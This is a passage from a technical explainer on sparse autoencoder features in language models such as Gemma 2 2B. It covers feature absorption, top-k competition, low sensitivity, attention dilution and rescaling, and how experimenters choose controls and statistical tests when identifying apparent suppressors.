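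A probe can reveal the mistake. According to Barez and colleagues, the sign is that the probe responds strongly, the feature doesn't, and another active feature's direction aligns with the probe's. The ablation that Chanin and colleagues used can then confirm that the other feature carries the concept, provided it is done in a layer where the model still uses the information at that token. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations at the word had little effect after layer 17, because attention had already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt.

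### How width and sparsity affect absorption

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active features per token. Two studies from 2026 give more detailed measurements for Gemma 2 2B.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 36 SAEs for feature absorption, using the first letters of tokens. They counted a token as absorbed if a probe identified its first letter, none of the letter's main features was active, and another feature contributed enough along the probe's direction. Top-k SAEs with about 65,000 features, 20 to 40 of them active per token, had average absorption rates of 22 to 32 per cent. The rate was at most 2.4 per cent in top-k SAEs with 160 or more active features per token, and at most 7.8 per cent in ReLU SAEs.

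Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared four types of SAE in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The Matryoshka version also requires small groups of features to reconstruct the model's activity without the rest, which favours general features. The table gives the average absorption, in per cent, after training on 500 million tokens.

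| Type of SAE | 16,000 features, about 80 active | 16,000 features, about 160 active | 65,000 features, about 80 active | 65,000 features, about 160 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 9.3 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| JumpReLU | 13.5 | 4.8 | 27.1 | 12.8 |
| Matryoshka | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| ReLU | 27.4 | 25.4 | 51.8 | 50.3 |

(The larger ReLU SAEs had about 107 and 220 active features, so their columns are not an exact match.)

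A fourfold increase in width roughly doubled or tripled absorption in all but the Matryoshka SAEs. Doubling the number of active features more than halved absorption for BatchTopK and JumpReLU but made little difference for ReLU. More training data didn't reliably reduce it. In the larger BatchTopK SAE with 80 active features, absorption was 10.1 per cent after 5 million tokens and 25.0 per cent after 500 million.

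The two studies report very different absorption rates for ReLU SAEs, probably because they measured different things. Ghosh and colleagues' score includes concepts that other features only partly take over, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted only cases where the main features were completely silent. They also found that very sparse ReLU SAEs often had no proper feature for a letter, in which case most misses don't count as absorption. So rates from different studies are hard to compare.

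A feature can absorb tokens from another feature without being a narrower version of it. In one top-k SAE, the main feature for tokens starting with S missed 682 of them. Other features absorbed 486 of these, and one of those features absorbed 306. It responded to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "estanding", and only 56 per cent of the tokens it responded to started with S. Experimenters looking for absorption should therefore check every active feature against the probe, including those whose labels don't suggest a subcategory.

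### Competition under a top-k rule

In a top-k SAE, a feature can also become inactive when its own input hasn't changed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE that keeps the two largest of three features. For an input *x*, the features' pre-activations are 1, *x* + 2 and 2 − *x*.

| *x* | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Is the first feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
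| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes |

The first feature's pre-activation is always 1, but its activation falls to zero in the middle row. Someone who recorded only activations might conclude that values of *x* near zero suppress it.

Absorption in top-k SAEs often involves this kind of competition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at tokens where a more specific feature was active and the letter's main feature was not. In SAEs that keep 20 features, the main feature's pre-activation was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random feature. But the main feature usually wasn't close to being selected. In SAEs that keep 80 or more features, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

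A positive pre-activation therefore shows that competition alone silenced a feature only if it is as high as the feature's pre-activation for the same trigger in a neutral context.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that BatchTopK also selects features by rank, but across a whole batch. A feature could then drop out because of strong features in an unrelated text in the same batch. Using a fixed threshold when running the trained SAE avoids this.

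This general kind of competition can reproduce many of the effects that physiologists measured. Mengchen Zhu and Christopher Rozell's 2013 simulation of surround suppression, in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, also produced end-stopping and cross-orientation suppression without separate adjustments for each effect. Every active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their receptive fields. A unit with an activity of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.5 with its neighbour subtracts 0.4 from the neighbour's input.

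The competing units in Zhu and Rozell's simulation represent neurons, so if the visual cortex works this way, the suppression happens in the cortex itself. An SAE is not part of the language model, so suppression that comes only from the top-k rule is a property of the SAE. The rule is also less selective than the competition in their simulation, because a strong feature can displace another even if their directions don't overlap.

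ReLU SAEs have no explicit rule that makes features compete, but feature absorption shows that training can build similar competition into the encoder weights. This competition affects the pre-activations themselves, so comparing them with the activations doesn't reveal it, and the experimenter needs a probe.

### Features that often miss their own concept

Some features respond unreliably even when nothing in the text suppresses them. In the study by Tian and colleagues described earlier, some well-labelled features failed to activate on many of the texts that a language model had written to resemble their activating examples. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it.

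The researchers gave the writing model 15 activating examples for each feature and no label. In early tests, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. They measured sensitivity in 29 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

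These trends match those for absorption, which is one cause of low sensitivity. It is probably not the only one. Sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, although Ghosh and colleagues found little absorption in SAEs of that type. (Their measurements cover only first letters, so other concepts might behave differently.)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues identified two further reasons for misses. First, the language model may represent the concept only weakly in some texts. The main features for B and M missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" and "me-", even where a probe identified the letter. Other features absorbed only 1 of these 84 misses for B and 6 of 243 for M. Second, the feature's label may be inaccurate. The feature that best covered the letter B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent a B near the start of a token.

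Low sensitivity can make almost any candidate look like a suppressor in a small sample. If a feature responds to 87 per cent of suitable texts, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will miss at least one of ten texts containing "river", even if the word has no effect. In that case, the feature will miss matched texts without "river" just as often. An experimenter should measure how often the feature misses suitable texts before testing any suppressors, then compare texts that differ only in the candidate. If the feature responds to 35 of 40 control texts but only 12 of the 40 versions with "river", low sensitivity doesn't explain the difference.

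### Dilution and rescaling

The next two causes affect the language model itself, so they can weaken both MLP neurons and SAE features. The first is dilution of attention. A head computes its attention weights by applying the softmax function to a score for each token. If the trigger has a score of 2 and *n* other tokens have a score of 0, the trigger's weight is

*e*² / (*e*² + *n*)

This is 0.42 for 10 other tokens and 0.07 for 100. If a feature at the end of a sentence depends on what this head moves from the trigger, adding 90 irrelevant tokens would remove more than four fifths of that input, even though none of them specifically suppresses the feature. At the trigger itself, the residual stream already contains the trigger word, so dilution matters mainly for information from earlier words such as "loan".

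A word that attracts attention has a more specific effect. With 10 other tokens in the text, adding a neutral one lowers the trigger's weight from 0.42 to 0.40. Adding a word with an attention score of 4 lowers it to 0.10, because that word counts for as much as 55 neutral tokens. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by replacing the candidate with other words while keeping the length constant, or by reading the attention weights directly from the model.

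The second cause is layer normalization, the rescaling step described earlier. Suppose the activity has a length of 10 and a component of 6 along a neuron's input weights. A context then adds activity of length 10 at right angles to both the existing activity and the weights. The total length becomes √200, or about 14.1, so after rescaling the neuron's input falls by 29 per cent, from 6/10 = 0.60 to 6/14.1 = 0.42.

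Rescaling affects all the neurons in that layer's MLP at the same position. Those whose weights are perpendicular to the added activity should all lose the same proportion of their input, measured as the pre-activation minus the neuron's constant. To confirm the cause, the experimenter can run the suppressing text with the scaling factor from the neutral text. If the drop disappears, rescaling explains it. Barez and colleagues warn that results with a fixed factor may not describe the real model when an intervention would have changed that factor, so this run is useful only for diagnosis.

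An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the activity before the next rescaling, so only rescaling in earlier layers can affect its features.

Dilution and rescaling are suppression in the broad sense that Bonds and Carandini described in vision. But it would be wrong to attribute the drop in response to the meaning of one word when many other words would also have caused it.

### Unnatural text

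Masked sentences and optimized prompts can disturb the model as a whole. If they do, many unrelated features will also change at the trigger, and the model will usually be worse at predicting the text that follows. Recording a few hundred other features in the same runs takes little extra compute and shows how widespread the disturbance is.

A good control for a prompt optimized to suppress the target feature is one that the same method has optimized to suppress an unrelated feature, since both will be about equally strange. If they lower the target feature's response by the same amount, the words in the first prompt are probably not specific suppressors. If only the first prompt lowers it, the experimenter can put its words into ordinary sentences and test whether they still lower the response.

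### Choosing controls

The table shows what to expect from an SAE feature when the experimenter adds a candidate suppressor to text that contains the trigger. The matched text has the same length and form but replaces the candidate with a different word.

| Cause | Activation | Pre-activation | Probe for the concept | Feature in matched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absorption in a ReLU SAE | falls | falls | steady | usually steady |
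| top-k competition alone | falls to zero | steady | steady | depends on the other features |
| low sensitivity | often zero | often low | varies | misses just as often |
| dilution or rescaling | falls | falls | usually falls | falls by a similar amount |
| specific suppression | falls | falls | falls | steady |

A low response can have several of these causes at once. The probe matters because absorption and specific suppression in a ReLU SAE may differ only in the table's probe column.

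If every training example of "bank" near "river" is about riverbanks, the probe may learn to treat "river" as evidence against finance, and its output may fall for that reason alone. The training set should therefore include sentences such as "The bank by the river approved the loan". The experimenter should record the strength of the probe's output as well as its yes-or-no answer, since the Indonesian verbs show that the answer can be correct even when the signal is weak. For an MLP neuron, a steady probe output doesn't rule out suppression, because the neuron can be inhibited while other parts of the model still represent the concept.

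A second SAE helps show whether a drop in response depends on the first one, but finding the same feature in both can be difficult. Ghosh and colleagues matched BatchTopK features from SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. Both methods chose the same partner for 83 per cent of features, but only 29 per cent also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Weaker matches could be misleading. In a ReLU example with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

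It is therefore common to find no close match, and this is little evidence for or against suppression. If there is a close match and its response doesn't fall, the first dictionary probably caused the drop. A second SAE of the same type and size may well absorb the same cases, so a smaller SAE or a Matryoshka SAE is a stronger test.

Held-out texts protect against chance findings. If an experimenter tests 5,000 words that have no effect, using a significance threshold of 0.01, about 50 will look like suppressors. The largest drop is misleading too. If each word's average effect has a standard error of 0.5, the largest of 5,000 chance drops will typically be about 1.8. The experimenter should use one set of texts to choose perhaps 20 candidates, then fix the list and the measure before testing them on held-out texts. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each keeps the chance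 of any false positive to about 5 per cent.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in *HiPACE* to study how SAEs represent families of related nouns. They use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which one shared direction replaces several specific features. Their original measure depended heavily on family size, so they developed new measures on 50 families, settled on one for each of two layers, and then tested them on new families. The correlations with their theory's predictions weakened slightly, from −0.68 to −0.61 in one layer and from −0.93 to −0.91 in the other.

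They also replaced the members of each family with nouns from other families and repeated the analysis 500 times. None of these random groupings gave correlations as strong as the real families did. On a different measure, which they had not chosen for the test, the real families did no better than many of the random groupings.

The equivalent test for a candidate suppressor is to take pairs of matched texts, randomly swap which text in each pair counts as the one with "river", and recalculate the average drop, repeating the process 999 times. If the real drop is larger than all the random ones, the probability of such a result by chance is 0.001.
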